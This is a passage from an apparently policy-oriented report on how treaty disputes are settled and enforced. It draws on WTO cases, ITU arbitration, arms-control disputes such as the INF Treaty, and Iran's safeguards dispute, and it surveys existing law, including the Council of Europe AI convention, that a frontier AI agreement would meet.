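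| Resolution, then amendment | 16 months for the resolution; over ten years for the amendment | Strong evidence of meaning, then a binding rule for states that accept it | In practice any party at first; later, over a third of the parties by not ratifying | Ratifications stop |
| Private commission | Soon for the conduct, over three years for the definition | An agreed meaning between the two governments | Either government | The same complaint returns every session |

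A private commission is the best place to start when the accused government might change its conduct if it can do so quietly. The commission needs a deadline, or the government can use it to delay. After perhaps six months, the complaint should go to an independent board that can publish a finding. The treaty should state that this board may interpret the text, since such a provision would have answered most of the American argument about the board's mandate. A conference can then confirm or overturn the board's reading, and the treaty should specify whether that reading applies in the meantime.

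It is harder to decide what should happen if a government ignores the finding. Suspending Starlink's frequency assignments, as Iran asked, would have affected customers in more than a hundred countries because of terminals in one. Governments are unlikely to give a board that power, and a board that had it might not dare to use it. A narrower penalty would be more credible, such as barring the notifying administration from registering new satellites for the same operator until it complies. The treaty could also exempt a notifying administration that can show the complaining state wants the terminals disabled to enforce a blackout. Iran would probably have opposed this exemption, but its delegates would at least have had to argue about blackouts before the conference adopted the rule.

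## Taking a dispute to a court or trade panel

If a treaty board's finding has no effect, the complaining state can look for a court, an arbitral tribunal or a trade panel to hear the dispute. Their rulings normally bind the states in the case. At the WTO, the losing state also gets a deadline to comply, and if it misses the deadline, the winner is allowed to retaliate. A government that already wants to change an unpopular rule may find a ruling useful because it can blame the ruling for the change.

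Getting the other state's consent is usually the obstacle to bringing a case, but WTO members consent to panels by joining. An accused member can block only the first request for a panel. On 24 November 2026 the United States blocked Brazil's first request over American tariffs of up to 37.5%. Exame's *EUA bloqueiam na OMC pedido do Brasil contra tarifas de até 37,5%* (2026) explains that Brazil can ask again at the meeting set for 17 December, and that a panel will then be set up automatically.

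The WTO's rules aim for a ruling in about a year if nobody appeals. Its first case on telecommunications took far longer.

### The price of a call to Mexico

When someone in Chicago calls Guadalajara, the American phone company pays a Mexican company to carry the call from the border to the person who answers. In 2000 the United States complained that Mexican rules kept this payment, the settlement rate, too high. Telmex, the former monopoly, had faced competition in long-distance calls since 1997, and 27 companies offered them by the time of the case. But three rules prevented them from competing for incoming calls:

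- All Mexican companies had to charge the same settlement rate.
- The company with the most outgoing calls to a country negotiated that rate for everyone. For the United States, this was Telmex.
- Each company that connected to foreign networks received a share of incoming calls equal to its share of outgoing calls the month before. If it received more, it had to pass the extra calls to its competitors.

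A small company that secretly offered AT&T half price would have gained nothing, because its share of incoming calls would have stayed the same. In *Mexico*, Neven, an economist, and Mavroidis, a trade lawyer, conclude that the rules produced roughly the price a monopolist would choose.

American phone companies could not avoid the charge by building their own lines in Mexico either, because foreigners could own at most 49% of a long-distance company. In its first submission to the panel, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) compared Telmex's rates with its own estimates of the most a call could cost Telmex. For about 200 medium-sized cities, Telmex charged 8.5 US cents a minute, while the estimated maximum cost was 3 cents. In a third zone, it charged 11.75 cents, while the estimated maximum was 9.28 cents. Mexico did not accept these estimates.

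### How the panel read two vague terms

Mexico had adopted the Reference Paper, a set of rules on competition in telecommunications that WTO members could add to their commitments in whole or in part. One section requires a "major supplier" to connect other companies at "cost-oriented rates that are transparent, reasonable, having regard to economic feasibility". Another requires governments to maintain "appropriate measures" to prevent major suppliers, "alone or together", from engaging in "anti-competitive practices". The Reference Paper doesn't define "cost-oriented" or "anti-competitive practices", though it gives three examples of such practices.

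The Spanish text of Mexico's commitment uses *basadas en costos*, "based on costs", for "cost-oriented". Mexico argued that this wording left room for other aims, such as building networks and serving poor areas. It also pointed to benchmark rates from the ITU and the FCC. The United States replied that those benchmarks were never meant to represent costs. In its rebuttal, USTR called Mexico's reading "so broad it would end up meaning nothing".

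The panel also used the ITU's non-binding recommendations on settlement rates, which discuss what costs a rate should reflect. It concluded from these, the practice of other WTO members and Mexico's own law that long-run average incremental cost was a suitable measure. This is the extra cost per minute of providing the service, including any equipment the company has to add for it. The panel then compared the international rates with what Telmex charged for completing calls inside Mexico, allowing for the cost of the switch at the border. The international rates were substantially higher, so they were not cost-oriented.

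The panel decided that the term "anti-competitive practices" covered price-fixing and market-sharing. Price-fixing is not among the Reference Paper's three examples, which are unfair cross-subsidies, misuse of competitors' information, and withholding technical information. The panel started with a dictionary, which defined the term as conduct that lessens competition. It found further support in the competition laws of WTO members, a recommendation by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and the Havana Charter, a 1948 trade treaty that never took effect.

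Mexico then argued, with the European Union's support, that companies cannot restrict competition where the law allows none. It said Telmex and its competitors had only obeyed the rules. The United States answered that this would let a government escape its commitment by ordering the conduct it had promised to prevent. The panel agreed, citing Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, which bars a state from using its internal law to justify breaking a treaty. Competition authorities sometimes excuse companies for conduct that a state has ordered, but the defendant here was Mexico, which had written the rules. Even Neven and Mavroidis, who disagree with most of the ruling, accept this part.

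### Five years to change three rules

The United States won only part of its case. The panel's findings covered companies that send calls over their own networks, but not those that only lease capacity. Neither government appealed. Neven and Mavroidis suspect that Mexico's government was glad to have an outside reason to weaken Telmex, because it had met strong political pressure when it tried to open the market before.

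The WTO adopted the ruling on 1 June 2004, and the two governments announced a settlement. ITU's *World Trade Organization Dispute Settlement Body Adopts Panel Report on Mexican Measures* gives the terms. Mexico had two months to abolish the three rules and let companies negotiate their own rates, and thirteen months to license companies that resell international calls. In return, the United States accepted Mexico's continued ban on "international simple resale", in which a company sends calls over leased lines and bypasses the settlement system. The agreement did not set a cost-oriented rate, but the two sides expected negotiations to produce one. Once Mexico had complied, they would notify the WTO that the dispute was settled, as long as the rates on offer did not rise above those agreed in May 2004.

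Mexico had carried out the plan by July 2005, according to a World Bank study by Wellenius, Galarza and Guermazi, nearly five years after the United States first asked for talks on 17 August 2000. The United States waited 18 months before requesting a panel, according to the dates in the European Commission's *WT/DS204*, so the panel was not responsible for all of the delay. WTO remedies apply only to the future, so American companies got no refund, and a government that expects to lose can benefit from a slow case.

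### Whether the panel went too far

Neven and Mavroidis think the result probably did more good than harm, but they object to how the panel reached it. Their main objection is that Mexico was the exporter, since an American company that pays Telmex to complete a call is buying a Mexican service, and Mexico had made no promises about the price of its exports. They think the Reference Paper protects foreign companies that set up business inside a country, and that the panel should have dismissed the case.

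They add that, in a 1997 report, the telecommunications negotiators had set aside disputes over traditional settlement rates. The panel read that report as covering only rates that discriminate between countries. On price-fixing, they argue that the governments knew about cartels and had agreed elsewhere only to consult about them, and that a panel "cannot invent obligations".

Sidak and Singer (2004), in *Uberregulation without Economics*, object instead that the ruling cites no economic research in its 227 pages and 1,052 footnotes, even though terms such as "cost" and "market power" are economic. They call its reasoning "overwhelmingly lexical". They also note that Telmex's rate met the ITU's target and was well below the FCC's benchmark. Laura Sherman, who took part in the negotiations, defends the panel in *Clarifying the meaning of WTO telecommunications obligations*.

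The objection about exports is the most serious, because it concerns whether Mexico had made the promise at all. The objection about price-fixing is weaker. The Reference Paper introduces its three examples with "in particular", so the list is open, and the words "alone or together" suggest that the drafters were thinking of companies acting jointly. It would also be odd for a rule against anti-competitive practices to leave out the practice that competition laws condemn most strongly. The panel had to choose some measure of costs because the drafters had left the term open. The parties could have avoided that argument by naming a method in the text.

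### The ITU's unused arbitration clause

Article 56 of the ITU Constitution lets members settle disputes about the ITU's treaties by negotiation, through diplomatic channels or by any other method they agree on. If they use none of these, either side may start an arbitration under Article 41 of the ITU Convention. Each side then appoints an arbitrator, but Article 41 provides no substitute if one side refuses.

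The *Optional Protocol on the Compulsory Settlement of Disputes* (1992), reproduced on Likumi.lv, fills that gap by committing its parties to "compulsory arbitration" of disputes about the ITU Constitution, the Convention and the regulations. If one side does not appoint an arbitrator within three months, the ITU's Secretary-General appoints one at the other side's request.

The protocol binds only the states that have joined it. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Optional Protocol on the Compulsory Settlement of Disputes Relating to the Constitution* lists 64 parties, about a third of the ITU's 194 members, and the most recent accession was Libya's, in 2007. The United States, China, Russia and Iran are not on the list. Norway and India signed in 1992 but never ratified.

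Because of these gaps, the protocol does not help in the disputes described earlier. Iran cannot use it against Norway over Starlink, since neither is a party. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are parties, but they cannot use it to challenge Russia's jamming because Russia is not a party. Canada and Luxembourg could not use it to challenge the American satellite power limits.

By 2013 no government had used the protocol, and there is no sign of a case since. A lack of consent cannot fully explain this, because the 64 parties include neighbours such as Belgium and the Netherlands that could take each other to arbitration. They may not need to. Two regulators dealing with interference at a border usually want someone to retune a transmitter that week, and their engineers can arrange this faster than three arbitrators could.

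### When a state pleads its own security

A state can accept a court in general and still insist that some subjects are not the court's business. The standard WTO text is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Under paragraph (b), nothing prevents a member from taking any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in three situations:

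1. the action relates to nuclear materials;
2. it relates to trade in arms, or in other goods supplied directly or indirectly to a military establishment;
3. the member takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

The United States has long maintained that the words "it considers" cover the whole paragraph. On this reading, a state alone judges its security, and a panel can only record that the state has invoked the exception.

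A panel first ruled on this in *Russia–Traffic in Transit*. In 2016 Russia restricted Ukrainian trucks and trains crossing its territory on the way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Ukraine complained, and Russia invoked the third situation. Russia argued that the panel could not review the matter, and the United States agreed.

In April 2019 the panel rejected Russia's argument about jurisdiction. It held that a panel can decide whether there is a war or an emergency, because that is a question of fact. Otherwise the list of three situations would serve no purpose. The panel took "emergency" to mean something like armed conflict, a serious crisis or general instability around a state, not an ordinary political or economic quarrel. Once an emergency exists, the state decides what its essential security interests are and what is necessary to protect them. It must do so in good faith, and the measure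 must have a plausible connection to the emergency. Russia met this test easily because its relations with Ukraine had been in crisis since 2014. It won the case, and neither side appealed.

In 2020 another panel applied the same test to Saudi Arabia, which had broken off relations with Qatar. The panel accepted that Saudi Arabia could stop a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers. It did not excuse Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a television pirate that was copying the broadcaster's programmes, because it saw no connection between that failure and Saudi security.

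Unlike Russia, the United States lost its cases, which concerned tariffs on steel and aluminium. President Trump imposed the tariffs in 2018, at 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, saying this would preserve the industries that supply the armed forces. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye filed complaints. The United States cited a worldwide glut of steel, but in December 2022 the panels ruled that the glut was not grave enough to be an emergency in international relations. The Biden administration rejected the rulings, kept the tariffs and appealed. It also said it would ask WTO members to adopt its reading of Article XXI as the official interpretation.

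The panels have the better reading of the text. "It considers" directly precedes "necessary", and whether a war exists at the time of the measure is a question of fact. A government that faces a real crisis also loses very little under this test, as Russia's case showed. The American position has a practical advantage, because a state that believes its safety is at stake will not obey three trade specialists who have not seen its intelligence. Drafters who want a self-judging exception should attach "as determined by that party" to the whole clause. Those who want review should specify what the state has to show.

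### The complaint over chip exports

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking machines. China requested consultations at the WTO on 12 December, three days after the steel rulings. According to USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, China relies on four agreements. Its main claims under the GATT are that the controls discriminate between countries (Article I), restrict exports (Article XI), and break the rules on publishing and administering trade measures (Article X).

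The case has barely moved since February 2023, when the United States let Taiwan join the consultations but refused Russia because of the invasion of Ukraine (Taipei Times, 2023). Those two replies were still the latest filings on USTR's page in January 2026, and the page listed the dispute as pending. China could have asked for a panel after 60 days of consultations, but the page shows no panel.

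A panel that followed the Russian case would probably view the chip controls more favorably than the steel tariffs. The United States says that China's armed forces use such chips to design weapons, so it could invoke the second situation, which covers goods for a military establishment, without having to prove an emergency. China could answer that most of the chips go to civilian companies. The panel would then have to decide how many civilian buyers a control can affect before its military purpose is no longer plausible, which no WTO ruling has settled.

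China may also have its own reasons for not pressing the case. It has since restricted exports of gallium, germanium and rare earths, citing national security, and a ruling that narrowed the exception would apply to those controls too. The closest comparison also suggests that governments settle such disputes politically. In 2019 Japan tightened export licences for three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers need. South Korea requested a panel (antidumping.vn, *Panels established to review Indian tech tariffs, Colombian duties on fries*) but withdrew the complaint in 2023 when the two governments repaired their relations.

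### Appeals that nobody can hear

Even if China won, the ruling would probably have no legal effect. A WTO panel's report binds the parties only after the members, meeting as the Dispute Settlement Body, adopt it. Adoption is automatic unless one side appeals, and then it has to wait for the Appellate Body. That body needs three members to hear a case, and it has had too few since 11 December 2019 because the United States has blocked all new appointments. The United States blocked them for the hundredth time on 25 September 2026 (McLoone, 2026, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*).

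The Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body* summarises the American complaints, including missed deadlines, the treatment of past rulings as binding precedent, and readings that added to members' obligations. The complaint about added obligations is close to what Neven and Mavroidis said about the panel in the Mexican case, which the United States won.

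The losing side can now "appeal into the void" and leave the case undecided for as long as the vacancies last. According to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026), the WTO's legal director counted 25 such appeals, including four in the past year. The United States did this with the steel rulings and again in early 2026, after China won a case over American tax credits. The European Union did the same in November 2025, when it appealed a ruling that Indonesia had won on stainless steel duties.

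Some members have set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). The WTO's rules allow two members to agree on arbitration, and in 2020 a group including the European Union, China and Brazil promised to use it for appeals among themselves. By March 2026, 61 of the WTO's 166 members had joined the MPIA and arbitrators had decided two appeals under it, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*.

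One of the two cases concerned Colombian duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. The European Union won the appeal, and in October 2025 a second panel found that Colombia had still not fully complied. EIN Presswire's *Members adopt panel report in frozen fries case* reports that Colombia disagreed but promised to follow the ruling. Indonesia is outside the arrangement, so the European Union could appeal Indonesia's case to a WTO appeals body that is unable to hear it. The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, has since urged Indonesia to join.

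She also told reporters it was a myth that the system did not work. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports 55 new cases since the paralysis began. In the two years to March 2026, members adopted five panel reports without an appeal, and the parties settled eight other disputes. The system therefore still works when both sides want an answer, but no longer works against a government that does not want one, unless that government has joined the MPIA.

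### How often treaties provide for judges

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos drew a random sample of more than 200 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection, covering trade, the environment, human rights and security. About half had no provision for settling disputes, and some of the rest required only talks. Such provisions were more common where governments were strongly tempted to break the agreement or could not foresee how it would work out. That pattern suggests that a treaty on a fast-changing technology would usually include one.

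States use these clauses unevenly. WTO members have begun more than 600 disputes since 1995. The International Court of Justice has received roughly 200 cases on all subjects since 1947, although several hundred treaties mention it. No state appears to have brought a case under the ITU's protocol. The WTO is used more partly because it does not need fresh consent for each dispute, and because companies losing money press their governments to complain.

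A clause that is rarely used may still be useful. A government may settle early because it knows that the other side could go to court, and nobody counts the disputes that never began. But this only works where the other side can actually go to court, so it explains little about a protocol that Russia, China and the United States have not joined.

### Signs that a dispute suits a court

Before filing a case, a government can check the points below. If the first is not met, the case will usually fail, while the others affect how useful a ruling would be.

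- **Consent that the other side cannot withdraw or stall.** A lawyer should follow the procedure to its last step, including appeals, and ask at each one what happens if the other government does nothing.
- **A question that evidence can answer.** Telmex's rates were public, and experts could argue about its costs. Whether China tested a nuclear device at Lop Nur depends on intelligence that the United States may not want to show to judges.
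- **A loser that can afford to lose.** Mexico had to change three rules that part of its government already disliked. The United States would have to give up what it regards as a military advantage over China.
- **Conduct that will outlast the case.** Settlement rates still mattered in 2005. A case about one model of chip could end after everyone had stopped buying it, so the complaint should challenge the rule and not the product.
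- **A reading that the complainant can live with.** The ruling against Mexico's price-fixing raised doubts about an American law of 1918 that exempts export cartels from competition rules.

Southland's complaint about the farm cooperative would do well on most of these. A receiver can record the signal, the meaning of "broadcast" is a legal question, and Northland would lose only one licence. But pilots cannot share a distress frequency with soil readings for five years. If both states have accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, Southland should ask it for provisional measures, a binding order the Court can make within weeks if waiting could cause irreparable harm. A WTO panel cannot make such an order, so a treaty that protects lives should not rely on that kind of panel.

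## Responding when the disagreement persists

A state that cannot take the dispute to a court, or whose opponent ignores the ruling, has to choose its own response. International law allows several, from a letter of protest to leaving the treaty. The more serious ones usually depend on the state's own judgment that the other side has broken the treaty, and if that judgment is wrong, the state may itself be in breach.

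### From protest to withdrawal

A state can protest without meeting any legal conditions. The protest should name the provision, the conduct and the reading that the state rejects, so that nobody can later claim it accepted them by failing to object. The state may also publish its complaint, unless the treaty makes the proceedings confidential, as the ABM Treaty did. But publicity may make it harder for the accused government to back down, and the accuser may have to reveal how it learned of the conduct.

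A countermeasure is an act that would normally break a duty but is lawful as a response to an earlier breach. The International Law Commission set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Before Southland stops sharing weather-radar data it has promised Northland, for example, it must ask Northland to end the interference and offer to negotiate, unless the matter is urgent. The measure must target only Northland, be proportionate to the injury, be reversible as far as possible, and stop when Northland complies. Southland could not jam the distress frequency in return, because countermeasures may not violate fundamental human rights and jamming would endanger pilots. Some treaties restrict retaliation further. A WTO member, for instance, needs the organisation's authorisation to retaliate.

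The United States used countermeasures under New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recounts that Russia suspended its participation in 2023, alleging American non-compliance. The United States called the suspension invalid and warned Russia. It then withheld data, missile-test measurements and visas for inspectors, and said it would reverse these steps if Russia complied. Both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads. Russia never resumed inspections, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

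Suspension under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention goes further, because it releases the parties from performing the treaty towards each other. It requires a material breach, which means either an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. In a treaty between two states, the injured party may then suspend or terminate all or part of it. With more parties, the choices are narrower:

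- All the other parties can suspend or terminate the treaty if they agree unanimously.
- A party that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender.
- Any other party can suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes every party's position. Disarmament treaties are the usual example.

Article 60 does not permit a state to suspend the protections that humanitarian treaties give people. A state that invokes Article 60 must normally give notice first under Article 65.

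A party can withdraw from a treaty even if no one has breached it, but it must follow the treaty's exit clause. Under Article 56, a party to a treaty without such a clause cannot leave unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. Even then, it must give 12 months' notice. North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1997. The UN Human Rights Committee answered that the covenant did not allow withdrawal, and North Korea later resumed reporting to the committee, according to Helfer's *Terminating Treaties*.

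### Acting before a judge has spoken

In 1978 France refused to let Pan Am passengers leave their plane in Paris because the airline had switched to a smaller aircraft in London. France and the United States disagreed about whether their 1946 air agreement allowed the switch. The United States prepared to ban Air France's flights to Los Angeles, but the two governments agreed to arbitration before the ban took effect. The arbitrators accepted the American reading and found the planned ban proportionate.

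Hungary and Czechoslovakia both misjudged what they could do in their dispute over the Danube. They had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams, but Hungary abandoned its share of the work. Czechoslovakia started an alternative project, and in May 1992 Hungary gave six days' notice that it was terminating the treaty. That October, Czechoslovakia diverted most of the river into its own canal.

The International Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that Hungary had terminated the treaty too early, because the diversion had not yet happened. The Court also rejected the diversion as a countermeasure, because taking most of a shared river was not proportionate. Czechoslovakia was right that Hungary had broken the treaty, but its own response was unlawful. The treaty remained in force, although for years neither side had carried it out as written.

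### The missile dispute that ended the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from having ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and in 2017 it publicly identified the missile as the 9M729. Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, later said that Russia had first flown the missile well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for a missile intended for ships or aircraft, and had then flown it a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. Together, the tests showed that Russia had a mobile missile with a prohibited range.

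Russia denied this and made three charges of its own.

| Charge | Reply | What they disagreed about |
|---|---|---|
| The 9M729 can fly further than 500 km | Russia: its maximum range is 480 km | Fact |
| American Mk-41 launchers in Romania can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles | United States: the site lacks the necessary software and equipment | Fact, and what counts as a prohibited launcher |
| Armed American drones are ground-launched cruise missiles | United States: drones return and land, so they are not missiles | Meaning |
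| Target missiles for defence tests have prohibited ranges | United States: the treaty permits such boosters for research | Mostly meaning |

Russia had a reasonable textual argument that the treaty covered armed drones. The treaty defined a cruise missile as "an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that stays aloft mainly by aerodynamic lift, and it applied to those that deliver weapons. An armed drone fits those words, although the drafters were thinking of weapons that fly one way. The two governments could have settled this with an agreed statement excluding reusable aircraft. An agreed statement would not have settled the dispute over the 9M729, which was about how far the missile could fly.

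The United States gave Russia the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved. In January 2019 it demanded that Russia verifiably destroy the missiles and launchers. Russia says it offered to show the missile in return for American steps on the Mk-41, but that the American delegation would only discuss destruction. A week later Russia displayed a launcher and launch container to journalists and foreign officers near Moscow. The United States and its main allies stayed away, which gave Russia an easy argument, but they were right that observers cannot determine a missile's range by looking at a parked launcher. Inspectors would have needed to examine the fuel tank and engine, or the test records.

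The treaty's Special Verification Commission met on the dispute in 2016 and 2017, but it could decide only by agreement and could not order an inspection. Ordinary inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001. Russia had spent years denying that it knew which missile the Americans meant, and the Americans did not want to expose their intelligence sources. An independent technical panel with access to both the missile and the Romanian site might have done better, but the treaty did not provide for one.

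On 4 December 2018 the United States declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply. Its NATO allies agreed that Russia had violated the treaty, and the Netherlands said that its own intelligence confirmed this. The United States suspended its obligations on 2 February 2019 and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia also suspended the treaty, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

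Article 60 clearly justified suspension if the American charge was true, because the missile ban was the purpose of the treaty. If the charge was false, the United States had no right to suspend the treaty but could still withdraw, because the exit clause let each party judge for itself whether "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. A mistake would have made American conduct unlawful only during the six months of notice. The Pentagon began making parts for its own missile in that period and flew one from an Mk-41 launcher 16 days after the treaty ended. The test proved that this type of launcher could fire a cruise missile from land, but not that the launchers in Romania were equipped to do so.

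In October 2020 President Putin proposed mutual inspections of the American launcher sites in Europe and Russian bases in Kaliningrad. Better evidence on the missile's range appeared five years later, when Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine since August 2025, and Ukrainian officials said that one had flown more than 1,200 km. If that is correct, the original American charge was true, unless Russia has modified the missile since 2019.

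### Iran and the date for declaring a new plant

Iran's dispute with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear activities, is mainly about whether a rule still applies. Iran's safeguards agreement requires it to give the IAEA design information on new nuclear facilities, and Code 3.1 of the subsidiary arrangements sets the deadline. The original code normally required the information 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In 2003, Iran accepted a modified version that requires the information as soon as the government decides to build.

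In March 2007, after the UN Security Council tightened sanctions, Iran told the Agency that it had suspended the modified code and returned to the original, arguing that its parliament had never ratified the change. The Agency answered that Article 39 of the safeguards agreement allows changes to the subsidiary arrangements only if both sides agree. The Agency's reading is much stronger. Governments normally accept such arrangements by exchanging letters, and Iran had applied this one for four years before objecting. Iran could not easily defend the suspension as a countermeasure, because the Security Council had imposed the sanctions, while Iran owed the information to the Agency.

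The deadlines under the two versions can be several years apart. In September 2009 Iran disclosed an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, with construction well advanced. Iran said it had decided to build there in the second half of 2007, after the suspension, and so did not yet have to report the plant to the Agency. Western governments said the project began earlier, at a time when even Iran accepted that the modified code applied. The two sides therefore disagreed about when the project began as well as which version applied.

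The Agency's legal adviser told its Board of Governors in March 2009 that Iran was acting inconsistently with the subsidiary arrangements. But because the Agency had accepted the original code for more than 20 years, he found it difficult to say that following it breached the safeguards agreement itself. A government that does not make this distinction may justify a severe response with a charge that the legal text does not support.

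In 2010 the Security Council ordered Iran, in Resolution 1929, to apply the modified code and stated that Iran could not change it unilaterally. Iran agreed to implement the code again under the 2015 nuclear deal, and Resolution 1929 lapsed when the deal took effect. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the code in February 2021. Iran treats the code as one of the deal's voluntary commitments, while the Agency says the duty comes from the safeguards agreement and does not end with the deal.

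On 12 June 2025 the Agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations on other grounds. Hours later, Iran announced another enrichment plant, which was already built. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day. In September, Britain, France and Germany used a procedure in the 2015 deal to restore the earlier UN resolutions, including Resolution 1929. Iran, Russia and China consider that step invalid, so the parties now also disagree about whether the Security Council's ruling on the code is in force. Iran and the Agency had not resolved their disagreement by the end of 2025.

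Article 22 of the safeguards agreement lets either side take a dispute about its interpretation to binding arbitration. Neither side has sought arbitration over the code. A ruling could have settled the legal question long before 2025, though it would not have revealed a hidden plant.

### What is known about enforcement

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) reviewed the statistical research on whether treaties work. They searched some 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies, 82 of which gave enough detail for a combined analysis of 53 treaties. Trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect overall.

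Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design choice associated with better results, unlike complaint procedures, oversight and transparency. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, co-author Mathieu Poirier defines an enforcement mechanism as one that provides for a specific sanction or consequence from a court, committee or other authority. The Radio Regulations Board would hardly qualify in the Starlink case, since it cannot suspend the system's frequencies. The results also do not show that retaliation by a single government works.

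The review included only treaties among more than two countries, which excludes most nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow. It also had to convert very different outcomes, such as child labour and migration, to a common scale. Governments may accept sanctions mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, so the sanctions may not have caused the better results. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that researchers have not studied some treaties well enough to show a benefit, but they still conclude that treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. That conclusion is too strong, because a lack of measurable effects in thin data does not show that a treaty failed. Their evidence is a reason to include a specific penalty when states will accept one, but not a reason to abandon inspections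 or publication.

### Choosing the terms of exit

Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, examined a random sample of 142 agreements, most of them between two states. Helfer reports that 60% had an exit clause, but more than half of the security agreements did not. In the later and larger sample in Koremenos (2016), *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, 70% of all agreements had one. An exit clause can encourage a cautious government to join, because the government can leave if others do or if circumstances change.

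Exit clauses most often require six or 12 months' notice. For an AI treaty, Finke proposes four months, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes six, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes 12. According to Finke, four months falls at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements whose notice periods Koremenos and Nau analysed, so roughly three-quarters require longer. In theory, a long period discourages a state from leaving just before it does something the treaty forbids, as *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) explains. The 86 agreements show which periods governments chose, but not which worked best.

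The notice period for withdrawal should be long enough for the other parties to detect preparations and respond. But a state that believes itself in danger may not wait, so a very long period could lead it to cheat or claim a material breach. The text should also specify what happens if a state suspends its notice. North Korea gave notice under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993 and suspended it one day before the three months ended. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving at once, claiming that only one day of the notice period remained. Many parties still do not recognise the withdrawal. A drafter can prevent such a claim by stating that a suspended notice lapses and any new one starts the full period again.

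Most exit clauses do not require reasons, but those in arms control treaties often do. The withdrawing state usually decides whether its reasons are good enough. A statement of reasons is still useful if it must identify the conduct the state objects to, because the other parties can then offer evidence or change that conduct. The treaty should require a meeting within the first month of the notice period, with technical experts present if the complaint is about facts.

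Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, withdrawal ends future duties but not responsibility for earlier breaches. All duties continue during the notice period, unless a party has validly suspended them. Drafters can also make some duties last beyond withdrawal. Many investment treaties protect existing investments for another 10 to 20 years, and a state that renounces the Geneva Conventions during a war remains bound until peace. In a technology treaty, secrets that inspectors learned should stay protected after a party leaves, pending cases should continue, and equipment that a state received as a party should remain under inspection or go back to the supplier.

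## Treaties and national laws that a frontier AI agreement would meet

As of December 2026, no treaty limits how companies or governments train frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The closest existing texts are a European human rights convention that is not yet in force and an understanding between the United States and China that neither government has presented as a treaty. A new agreement would also have to fit with trade and investment treaties, and with national laws that already use training compute as a measure. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

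### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. Parties promise to keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 16 requires them to assess risks and consider whether to ban particular uses, but the convention does not limit how capable a model may be.

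The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to eucrim, a European criminal law journal. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, which the European Union had made on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026). Under Article 30, the convention takes effect only after a further three months, so even if four more governments had ratified it on 24 October, it could not have entered into force before February 2027.

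Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) gives an explanation by Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". A government that signs gets credit for supporting a binding AI treaty but does not yet have to change its own law. Ratification usually requires work by ministries and parliament. It would also create a conference of the parties, which could develop shared expectations about what the convention requires, and some governments may not want that soon.

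Article 3 covers public authorities and companies that act for them. For all other companies, each party must declare whether it will apply the convention's main duties or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the duties, and Ukraine chose other measures. The European Union will apply the duties through its AI Act, but its declaration mentions only companies that place AI systems on the European market, make them available or use them there. The convention mostly excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use. A company that is still training a model could therefore fall outside both the declaration and the convention, although a frontier agreement would most need to cover training.

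A party also need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, as long as those activities comply with international law. The convention does not cover national defence. Article 27(2) is a disconnection clause for EU members.

A state could join both this convention and a frontier agreement without a treaty conflict, because the convention does not require anyone to permit a training run. But if drafters added a training limit to the convention by protocol, they would also need to change Article 3, because its exemptions for research, security and defence would exclude many of the runs they wanted to limit.

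### Two texts of one understanding

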